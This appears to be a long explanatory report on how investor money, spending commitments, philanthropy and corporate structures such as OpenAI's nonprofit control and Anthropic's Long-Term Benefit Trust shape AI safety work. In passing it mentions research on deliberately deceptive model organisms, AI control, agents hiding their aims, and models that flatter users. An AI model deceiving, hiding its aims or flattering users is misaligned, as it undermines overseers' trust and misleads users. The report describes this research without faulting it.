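Anthropic had raised so much from investors by the time of its filing that it could easily have afforded a short delay. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Huxiu reports that its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion and its operating profit was $974 million. If delaying a new model by three months had cost it a fifth of that quarter's revenue, it would have lost $2.3 billion in revenue. That would have turned the quarter's profit into a loss of about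 $1.3 billion, but it would have been less than 2 percent of Anthropic's cash.

Anthropic could go years without raising another funding round, so it avoids much of the pressure that staged financing puts on startups. Its large reserves, which came partly from venture capital, make it easier to be cautious.

Anthropic would find a long slowdown much harder to afford because it has committed to buying so much computing power. Huxiu counts more than $530 billion in purchases over the next eight to ten years, including about $115 billion from Google and $110 billion from Amazon. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Fortune reported that an amended filing in November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments of all kinds.

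Anthropic has bought as much computing power as a much larger company would need, which gives it a strong reason to keep growing even without pressure from investors. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is about $67 billion a year. If the $895 billion in computing contracts fell due evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year. Its other costs ran at about $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026. By this rough calculation, with no further growth it would spend about $41 billion a year more than it earned, and its cash would last a little over three years. It might resell some of the computing power or renegotiate the contracts, and it would probably cut other costs.

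OpenAI had less financial flexibility. According to Quartz, its costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion in 2025, and it had roughly $600 billion of infrastructure commitments to 2030. Spread over five years, that is $120 billion a year, about three times its annualised revenue in the summer of 2026, which ThePrint put at about $40 billion. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* said OpenAI was "under capital pressure today" and needed the stock market to fund its losses.

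OpenAI raised $122 billion from private investors in early 2026, though part of that money came with conditions. The round probably made it possible to postpone its public listing, but it wouldn't pay for the infrastructure. If OpenAI delayed its models for long, it would have to persuade investors to keep paying for capacity it wasn't using to grow.

Cash also doesn't stop customers from leaving, and they can move to a better model within weeks. If Anthropic delayed a model, losing customers would probably worry it more than losing a quarter's revenue. An agreement to slow down together would remove much of this risk, which helps explain why both companies prefer it to slowing down alone.

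### Real restraint or protection for the leaders?

Critics say the leading companies call for a slowdown because they want rules that would keep them in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to trusting the industry to regulate itself. Karpf points out that Amodei is asking to set the pace while running the company that is winning. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to go public and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion.

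Politico reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's representatives had also been quietly promoting their own bill in Congress. According to Lansing, the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people, but would leave many smaller harms unaddressed. Lansing also notes that Anthropic opposed a strict California bill in 2024 and endorsed a weaker one the next year. This comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic viewed the 2024 bill more favorably after lawmakers amended it.

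Anthropic has also made decisions that hurt it while its rivals remained free to act differently. In early 2026 it refused to allow the US military unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could seriously damage its reputation and put off customers, whatever the courts decided.

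Amodei claims more than this in his November essay, saying that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. One of the few such sacrifices with a known dollar figure is Anthropic's decision to stop selling to companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which Amodei has said cost several hundred million dollars. But the decision also kept some Chinese competitors from using Anthropic's best model, so it was not purely a sacrifice.

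Support from companies that trail Anthropic is some evidence against the critics. OpenAI had less revenue than Anthropic by the summer, so a rule that kept companies in their current positions would not obviously help it. But praising an essay does not commit a company to anything, and a trailing company may also hope that a slowdown will hold back the leader.

Whether the proposed rules would protect the leaders depends on their details. Suppose audits and embedded evaluators cost each developer $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's current revenue, but half the revenue of a startup that earns $100 million. This cost would discourage newcomers unless lawmakers exempted small companies or paid for the evaluators.

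If a law held every company to the same rate of improvement, the leader would stay ahead. If it instead capped capability until safety work caught up, rivals could close the gap while the leader waited, so a leader that supported such a cap would be offering to give up some of its advantage. Amodei's September plan refers to limits on the rate of progress, which is closer to the first kind of law.

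A rule that favours the leading companies can still make AI safer, and executives can want it for both reasons. The race models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both suggest that having fewer competitors usually lowers the risk. The public might benefit from such a rule even if Anthropic's shareholders benefited more, but the public would then depend heavily on a few companies keeping promises they have revised before.

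## Which kinds of AI safety work attract private money?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how much they spend on safety, but they publish some of the safety research they fund. Other companies sell safety tools as their main business, and donors and governments fund work that no company wants to buy. Companies mostly pay for safety work that helps sell a product, protects a customer or satisfies a regulator. Work that mainly protects other people depends much more on donations, public money and the convictions of a company's own staff.

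### Who has a reason to pay

| Who pays, and why | Example | What limits the spending |
|---|---|---|
| A developer, to improve its product | Training a chatbot to follow instructions | The work has to help sales |
| A customer, to avoid its own losses | Stopping an AI agent from leaking the customer's files | The customer ignores harm that costs it nothing |
| A developer, to obey the law | Testing a new model for dangerous abilities | The rules may be vague or weakly enforced |
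| Donors, governments or a developer with strong convictions, to protect outsiders | Studying how different companies' AI agents could cause an accident together | Nobody earns money from it |

The same research can serve several of these purposes, so work that a company starts for legal reasons can end up protecting outsiders too. Unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, first attracted interest because European privacy law lets people demand that companies erase their data. Researchers later adapted it to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, as Delaney, Guest and Williams explain in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024).

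Laws can quickly create spending on safety, but not always on the right things, because a company can comply with a law that requires a safety plan by writing a weak one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety plans as US and European compliance deadlines approached. But some of the plans lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

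### What AI companies publish

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or help with large-scale misuse. They assigned each paper to one topic.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Making better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 |
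| Robustness (behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 |
| Testing models for dangerous properties | 9 |
| Seven other topics | 11 |

They then asked whether work on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback does all three by making chatbots less likely to insult people or give illegal advice, and much more pleasant to use.

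Three topics had few papers and seemed unlikely to become more attractive to companies:

- **Model organisms** are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous in order to study the problem. One of the 80 papers was about them. They bring little good publicity, and they could hurt a company in court, because a company that has demonstrated a danger can't easily say it didn't know about it.
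- **Multi-agent safety** concerns accidents that arise when several AI systems interact. No paper had this as its main topic. If two companies' trading agents crashed a market together, it would be hard to tell which company to blame, so neither has much reason to prevent it.
- **Safety by design** means looking for new kinds of AI that are safer from the start, for example because a mathematical proof limits what they can do. It had two papers. The research could take many years, and the first such systems would probably be less capable than ordinary ones.

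Liability usually encourages companies to be careful, but the example of model organisms suggests it can also discourage them from looking for problems.

Commercial incentives don't explain everything that companies publish. Interpretability was the second most common topic, even though most customers would never notice progress in it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, perhaps more because of its history and values than for profit. Its researchers also pioneered model organisms. Venture capital can't be the only reason for the gaps, because the sample includes DeepMind, which belongs to Google and has no venture investors of its own.

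The count leaves out unpublished research, which could be a large omission. Companies may keep robustness work secret because publishing it would help attackers, and other safety work secret because publishing it would help competitors. The count also leaves out some relevant published papers that didn't meet the search criteria, such as DeepMind's work on how AI systems cooperate.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a much larger sample and a broader definition that includes reliability. Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI written by researchers at five companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and used a language model to identify 1,178 about safety or reliability. These made up a slightly larger share of the companies' papers (16 percent) than of the universities' (12 percent), after credit for joint papers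 was divided.

But the companies mostly studied how to train and test models before release. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words related to risky uses and effects, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive". Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers contained any of them.

| Subject | Company papers (of 1,527) | University papers (of 3,578) |
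|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their publications to accuracy as universities did, but only a third as large a share to misinformation. This difference is consistent with customers' money guiding research, because a wrong answer annoys the customer, while a phishing email harms someone else. Customers' money explains the research on medicine less well, since hospitals would presumably pay for safer tools.

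None of the papers on persuasion, flattery and addiction covered people becoming addicted to a chatbot or forming a relationship with it, the harm families described in their lawsuits against Character.AI. Only four papers in the collection were about moderating or filtering what a released system produces.

The keyword search is crude and would miss a paper about patients if its summary never mentioned hospitals or clinicians. Companies also study their released products privately, using records outsiders can't see, and may withhold evidence of harm because it could help people sue them. The universities' share was low too, perhaps because they lack those records. Besides profit, Strauss and colleagues blame a belief in catastrophic risks from AI, which they think has drawn researchers towards the model itself and away from how people use it.

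According to *Brainrot* (2026), the number of AI safety papers at leading conferences rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, or from 9 to 12 percent of the total. The counts include university papers, so they don't show how much of the research companies paid for.

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke used a language model to judge from their titles whether 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers were about safety. By 2025, the safety share had risen at OpenAI and fallen at Anthropic. However, readers pointed out that Finke had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, and that companies keep most of their work on improving language models secret. If a company writes 100 safety papers and 900 capability papers but publishes only 100 of each, safety makes up half of its published papers but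 only a tenth of all the papers it wrote.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counted words in 424 web articles and 180 research publications from OpenAI, and found that "safety" and "risk" were common while "ethics" was rare. But a company can describe almost any improvement to a model as safety work.

### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether common safety benchmarks, or standard tests, measure anything beyond a model's general ability. It combined the results of 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one score for each of 26 chat models. It then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test. The correlation can range from 100 percent, when the two rankings are identical, to −100 percent, when one is the reverse of the other.

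| What the test measures (a higher score is safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| Recognising what most people consider ethical | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Resisting tricks that people have written to get around a model's rules | −31% |
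| Not flattering the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −88% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. About half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a larger model. The researchers call presenting such an improvement as progress on safety "safetywashing."

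A test's scores can follow capability even if its designers meant it to measure something else. Suppose one model gives every answer 60 percent confidence and gets 60 percent right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. A second model gives every answer 99 percent confidence and gets 95 percent right, so it is overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.05 for the second, because it also rewards correct answers. Another measure, based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of just 20 percent with accuracy.

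The results suggest that investors who pay for more capable models will get some kinds of safety without asking for them. A model that knows more will repeat fewer misconceptions, so extra money for that kind of safety may add little. But the more capable models in the study flattered users more and knew more about weapons. A company that wants to fix those problems has to pay for that work separately.

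Researchers can still use a test with a high correlation to compare the same model before and after a new safety technique. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a test is good. The weapons test, for example, measures what a model knows, and a well-trained model might know how to make a poison but refuse to explain it. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may have changed.

Ren and colleagues name corporate publicity as only one of several causes of safetywashing. People tend to accept work as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher. Scientists also have a reason to describe ordinary capability work as safety when they apply for grants, so donors can be misled as easily as investors.

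### Companies that sell safety

Startups that sell AI safety have raised money and found buyers, mainly by protecting businesses from losses of their own.

| What the company sells | Example | Money | Typical buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for AI products against attacks and leaks | CalypsoAI | The security company F5 bought it for $180 million in 2025 | Businesses that use AI |
| Security tests of advanced models | Irregular | Announced $80 million of funding in September 2025 | AI laboratories |
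| Interpretability tools | Goodfire | Raised $150 million in February 2026 | AI developers and scientific institutes |
| Standards, audits and insurance for AI agents | AIUC | Raised $15 million in July 2025 | Companies that sell agents, and their customers |

Other security firms made similar purchases in 2025. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Check Point bought Lakera. These sales give venture funds a way to get their money back, but the sums may be too small to interest them. A fund that owned a fifth of CalypsoAI would have received about $36 million from its sale, compared with the $230 million from the one very large success in the earlier example of a $100 million fund.

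Irregular's tests could protect the public, for instance by showing whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, but the laboratories pay for them. Delaney and colleagues warn that a tester may go easy on an AI company to win more work from it, as some accountants have done with the companies they audit. A tester could be more likely to lose a customer by finding too many problems than by missing a danger to outsiders.

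Interpretability has attracted investors partly because it is useful for more than safety. Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, study a model trained on DNA. A tool that can find biological patterns inside a model might also find signs of deception, but a customer interested in biology may never pay the company to look for deception.

Anthropic goes further and argues that safety helps it sell its models. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in late 2025 that the market would reward safe AI and that no customer asks for a less safe product. The Menlo Ventures survey of why organisations change models is consistent with this claim, as is Tsoy's model, at least for accidents that hurt the customer. But customers can weaken safety without asking for a less safe product, by choosing a faster or cheaper one whose extra dangers fall on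 other people.

### Selling protection against AI attacks

Models that can find flaws in software are useful both to hackers and to the people trying to stop them. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore sell protection against a danger that their own models increase. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that both companies expect cyber-defence to become an important business. On the day OpenAI launched its Astra model, it held a separate session on the model's uses in security.

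Customers seem to find the tools useful. Erik Bernhardsson, a co-founder of the computing company Modal, said the company had partly replaced expensive security consultants with AI models. The co-founder of Town, which makes an AI assistant, said constant security checks used to cost too much but were now worth paying for.

The sales don't necessarily mean customers are better off than before the models existed. Suppose a new model makes hacking easier and costs a typical business an extra $100,000 a year on average. The developer sells the business a $60,000 tool that prevents $80,000 of the damage. The business is right to buy the tool, because doing so saves it $20,000. But after paying for the tool and absorbing the remaining $20,000 of damage, it is still $80,000 a year worse off than before the model, while the developer has gained $60,000 in revenue. A charity that can't afford the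 tool loses the full $100,000.

This gives the developer less reason to prevent the danger. Dotan and colleagues think public alarm about AI helps sell these tools, although they accept that OpenAI's warnings about a recent attack may have been sincere.

The example is too harsh if hackers would have got similar abilities from another company's model anyway. Many of the flaws are also in software that long predates these models, and fixing them makes everyone who uses that software safer. One founder told Dotan and colleagues that demand might fall once companies have repaired their older systems.

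### Should more alignment researchers start companies?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, an essay from the consulting firm AE Studio, argues that more of this work should happen in for-profit companies. Investors have far more money than donors, and they are used to funding experiments that will probably fail. Customers would quickly tell a startup whether its work was useful, while a researcher tackling alignment as a whole may not know whether they are making progress. A successful company would also give its employees the money and experience to start or fund others.

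AE Studio has a financial interest here, since the essay invites investors to ask AE Studio about safety startups. The essay still takes several objections seriously, including that customers will pull a company away from the original problem. Customers have today's AI systems, so they will pay for methods that work on those systems, even if the methods would fail on much more capable ones.

Suppose a startup makes software that checks the work of AI agents and has enough money for one new project. It could halve its false alarms, which would bring in $2 million of new contracts. Or it could try to detect agents that are hiding their aims, but that might take three years, and few customers would pay for it yet. The startup will probably choose to reduce false alarms, especially if it needs another funding round soon. If it makes the same choice every year, it may become a good security company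 that does no alignment research. Similarly, clean energy hardware companies turned to software once investors lost patience.

The essay's reply is that researchers could notice when a method stops working on more capable systems, and that this failure would be more convincing evidence than a theoretical argument. They could also improve the method step by step. But this works only if the company keeps testing its method on systems its customers don't use yet, and if the first failure isn't a disaster.

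Another objection is that alignment startups will make AI more capable. The essay argues that a few more companies would hardly matter because so many people already work on capability. It also cites AE Studio's survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70 percent of whom disagreed that people should avoid alignment research if it might also advance capability. The survey shows that most of these researchers accept some overlap, but it doesn't show whether they would expect a company under pressure from investors to keep the balance they want.

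According to the essay, alignment startups need investors who will wait for ambitious long-term projects, and AE Studio is trying to build a group of them because there are too few. The essay's case is therefore weaker for ordinary venture funds, which have to return money on a schedule.

Some donors now act as patient investors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, has begun investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it has no financial interest in the companies its AI policy grants might affect. Coefficient's investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new safety organisations, also makes venture investments, usually of up to $5 million but occasionally much more. Such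 investors can accept lower profits, but a startup may still need ordinary venture investors for later funding rounds.

### What donors and governments pay for

Donations to AI safety have grown very quickly.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
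| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Eight smaller or newer funders | $32 million | $238 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Manifund compiled these figures, many of which are estimates. The totals count some money twice because some funds give to others. The 2025 total also leaves out any funder whose giving that year is unknown. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives narrower figures for technical safety, security and training new people: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

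These sums are large compared with what safety startups have raised. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, was bigger than Goodfire's $150 million round. But the 2026 total is only about 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, calls the AI companies' own investment in safety staff a "rounding error" next to what they spend on making AI more powerful, though that is a columnist's rough estimate.

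Donors and governments have started to fill some of the gaps that Delaney and colleagues found. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the UK research agency ARIA and others offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. ARIA has also put £59 million into a programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, a form of safety by design. Coefficient Giving approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped develop AI control, methods for keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. Delaney and colleagues also found no company papers on control, but they expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. Donors can sometimes pay for the early research, and companies then pay to apply it.

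Other work is unlikely ever to attract investors, because nobody could charge the people who benefit. Coefficient Giving is paying $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress that anyone can use. It also supports MATS, which trains safety researchers. More than 80 percent of MATS's former participants work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. An investor who paid for the training would own no part of the researchers' later work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of a non-profit laboratory.

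Some AI safety work could cost AI investors money, so a venture fund with shares in an AI company would have little reason to pay for it. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offers grants, typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for research on AI policy, law and international cooperation, which could lead to stricter rules. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support speed limits on AI development, stronger liability laws and ways to switch AI systems off. The fund is also offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting safety inspections between competing laboratories.

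Governments pay for some of the same research, often in partnership with donors and companies. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control. These sums are modest, but governments can also pass laws that make companies pay for safety work.

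Safety research funded by donations still depends partly on the fortunes of the AI industry. More than half of the expected 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Much of the future money could come from the AI industry itself. The technology news site TNW cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10 percent of that a year would amount to $37 billion, though only some of it would go to AI safety.

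Venture capital helped create those fortunes, so it may indirectly pay for safety work that venture funds would never support. But most of the $370 billion depends on the value of AI companies. If that value fell by half, donors would have less to give just as the companies were trying to cut costs. Donors who own AI shares might also hesitate to fund a campaign for limits on the pace of AI development, which could lower the shares' value. Astralis, a foundation that expects to distribute about $100 million in 2026, avoids this conflict by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees.

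## Can a company's legal structure protect safety work from investors?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders expected that investors might one day want something bad for the public, so they structured their companies to make it hard for investors to impose their wishes. They used three devices: control by people with no financial stake in the company, a cap on what investors can earn, and legal forms that let directors consider more than shareholders' profit.

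Weiss calls this "aligned structuring" and applies two tests to it. The structure has to change what a company does, and it must not make the company lose so much money and talent that the public ends up worse off. Weiss thinks existing structures have trouble meeting either test.

### Control by outsiders

Founders and investors normally divide a startup's board seats. Giving control to outsiders who earn nothing from a launch removes the selfish reason to approve a dangerous one. OpenAI did this by putting its business under a nonprofit board, most of whose members held no OpenAI shares. Anthropic did it by letting a trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elect most of its directors.

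Whoever legally controls a company still needs other people's money, chips and labour. An investor can refuse to invest in the next round, a cloud company can withhold computing power, and a famous founder can threaten to leave.

Weiss shows with an example that even perfectly public-spirited outsiders may give in to an investor. A startup is running out of money, and its investor will pay for more work only if it releases its product immediately. With a few more months, the startup could add a safety feature that would raise the product's net value to society by 10. If the product is already worth 5 without the feature, the outsiders will release it, because society would get nothing from a bankrupt startup. Because of the investor's threat, society then loses the 10 that the feature would have added. If the product's net value without the feature is −5, the outsiders will let the startup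 fail, and society loses the 5 that the finished product would have been worth.

The example assumes the investor would carry out its threat. An investor who lets a startup fail loses its stake, so the outsiders could sometimes ignore the threat. A threat by skilled employees to leave is harder to ignore, because they can find another job within days.

Weiss also doubts that outsiders are good judges of risk. They usually know less about the technology than the founders and depend on them for information. Suppose founders recognise 90 percent of dangerous models but release half of those for profit. They then stop 45 percent of all dangerous models. Outsiders who recognise 40 percent and stop them all do slightly worse. If independent evaluators helped the outsiders recognise 70 percent, the outsiders would do much better than the founders. Outsiders therefore need good evidence as well as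 the power to act on it.

### Caps on investors' profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it decided it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and created a for-profit company to raise the money. Investors and employees could earn profits only up to a cap, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Later investors reportedly had lower caps, and the press reported that Microsoft's 2019 investment was capped at 20 times.

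A cap on investors' returns of 100 times their investment would rarely matter. In the earlier example of a $100 million fund, the one very large success returned 46 times its cost. With a cap of 20 times, the fund would have received $100 million from that company instead of $230 million. The fund's profit would have fallen from $200 million to $70 million, and its managers' carried interest from $40 million to $14 million.

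A cap that low could make investors more careful. In one version of the launch example, shareholders who had invested 100 preferred a fast plan, with a 10 percent chance of an exit at 2,000, to a careful plan worth 120 on average. If a cap limited them to ten times their money, the fast plan would be worth only 100 to them on average, and they would choose the careful one.

But as Weiss argues, a cap can also make investors less willing to wait. Suppose a company could launch now and be worth 800 for certain, or spend two years making its product safer for a 50 percent chance of being worth 3,000. Without a cap, waiting is worth 1,500 on average, so investors would wait. If a cap limits them to 1,000, waiting is worth only 500 on average, and they would rather launch. A cap discourages gambles on large payoffs, so it helps safety only when the gamble is the more dangerous choice.

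Caps also do little to restrain corporate investors, which can profit in other ways. A cloud company may buy a stake in an AI startup to get early access to its technology or to gain a large customer. If the startup later spends $10 billion on the cloud company's servers, and the cloud company keeps 30 percent of that as profit, it earns $3 billion that a cap on its shares doesn't limit. A venture fund usually profits only from its shares, so a cap restrains it much more.

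### Wider duties for directors

Most startups are ordinary Delaware corporations, whose directors work mainly for the shareholders' benefit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. OpenAI's business was a limited liability company, a form that lets owners rewrite managers' duties. It became a public benefit corporation in 2025.

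Weiss thinks the legal form makes little difference. Directors of an ordinary corporation can already pay for safety work if they can plausibly argue that it will benefit shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Venture investors also seldom sue founders. A company that wants more protection can ask its investors to promise not to sue, or it can give safety-minded shareholders a veto over certain decisions.

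This argument works best for safety work that also protects the company. In the earlier example of the coding agent, $10 million of testing would have saved strangers $30 million but brought the company nothing. Directors of an ordinary corporation would have trouble presenting that testing as good for shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation could defend it openly.

Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors who skipped safety tests would have little to fear from this duty, though, because only shareholders can sue to enforce it, not the other people affected. At a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

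### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote.

Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new AI team. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and some investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had wanted him removed lost their seats.

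The episode supports Weiss's point about informal power. The employees were probably a bigger threat to the board than the investors were, since the board could not run a laboratory without staff. But the employees also had a financial interest, because they were reportedly about to sell some of their shares in a deal, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Venture money may therefore have influenced the outcome partly through the employees.

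The dispute was about more than safety and profit, however. An independent review blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust, as described in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). According to OpenAI's summary of that review, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. The directors also explained very little to the staff at the time. They might have kept more support if they had given clear evidence that a launch was dangerous.

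*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there, against the directors' wishes.

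Fried therefore prefers a structure in which investors can remove the outsiders. He expects the outsiders to push for their mission but back down before investors lose patience. This would make another revolt less likely, but the outsiders could protect the public only as far as investors would tolerate.

### How investors changed OpenAI's structure

Although OpenAI's investors could not outvote the nonprofit, they could attach conditions to their money. Weiss cites a Reuters report that the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years. In the round of up to $40 billion announced in March 2025, SoftBank, the lead investor, could cut its commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

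In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit a large shareholding in place of full control. AI researchers, legal scholars and others, including at least three Nobel laureates, responded in April 2025 with an open letter called *Not for Private Gain*. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, to block the plan.

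The signatories wanted the nonprofit to keep full control of the business, including the power to dismiss its executives. They also wanted most of the nonprofit's directors to be independent and the attorneys general to keep their oversight. Weiss agrees that formal control matters but thinks the letter overemphasized it, because OpenAI would depend on investors' money and computing power whoever chose its directors.

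The signatories got part of what they wanted. OpenAI revised its plan in May 2025 and completed it that October, after both attorneys general agreed not to object.

| | Before the change | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's role | Controls the business | Owns shares, without full control | Appoints every director of the business |
| Investors' profit | Capped | Reportedly uncapped | Ordinary shares, apparently uncapped |
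| Legal form of the business | Limited liability company | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation |

The attorneys general also set conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that on safety and security, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profit, which is much stricter than the usual duty to balance the two. A safety committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the business's board, and within a year the Foundation had to have at least one other director who didn't sit on it. OpenAI must also tell Jennings in advance about major changes to its governance.

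This is the best evidence against Weiss's scepticism. The attorneys general could demand these terms because OpenAI had started as a charity, and they would have had no such power over an ordinary startup's reorganisation. The original structure gave public officials a part in the negotiations, though it didn't stop investors from demanding change.

The conditions may be weak in practice. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the board of the business, so most of the people meant to restrain the company also run it. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if its terms made it hard to go public. Weiss cites research finding that attorneys general often lack the resources to supervise nonprofits closely.

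Investors apparently got the profit cap removed but accepted control by the nonprofit. Power-law returns could explain why. Venture funds depend on rare, enormous gains, which a cap takes away. Outside control doesn't hurt investors until someone uses it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about its direction. They created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as part of a funding round led by the venture firm Spark Capital. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust was meant to help directors balance profit and the public benefit when their decisions could have consequences far beyond the company.

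The Trust has five seats. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The Trust holds special Class T shares, which gave it the right to elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors and eventually a majority. It has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

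In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That fits Weiss's concern about competence, although the trustees' main job is to choose directors, not to judge models.

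Before Anthropic listed on the stock market, one empty seat was enough to deprive the Trust of its board majority. The board had seven seats in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The Trust was entitled to fill four of them but had filled only three. Two founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and one director elected by investors held the others. These three could outvote the Trust's directors because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie.

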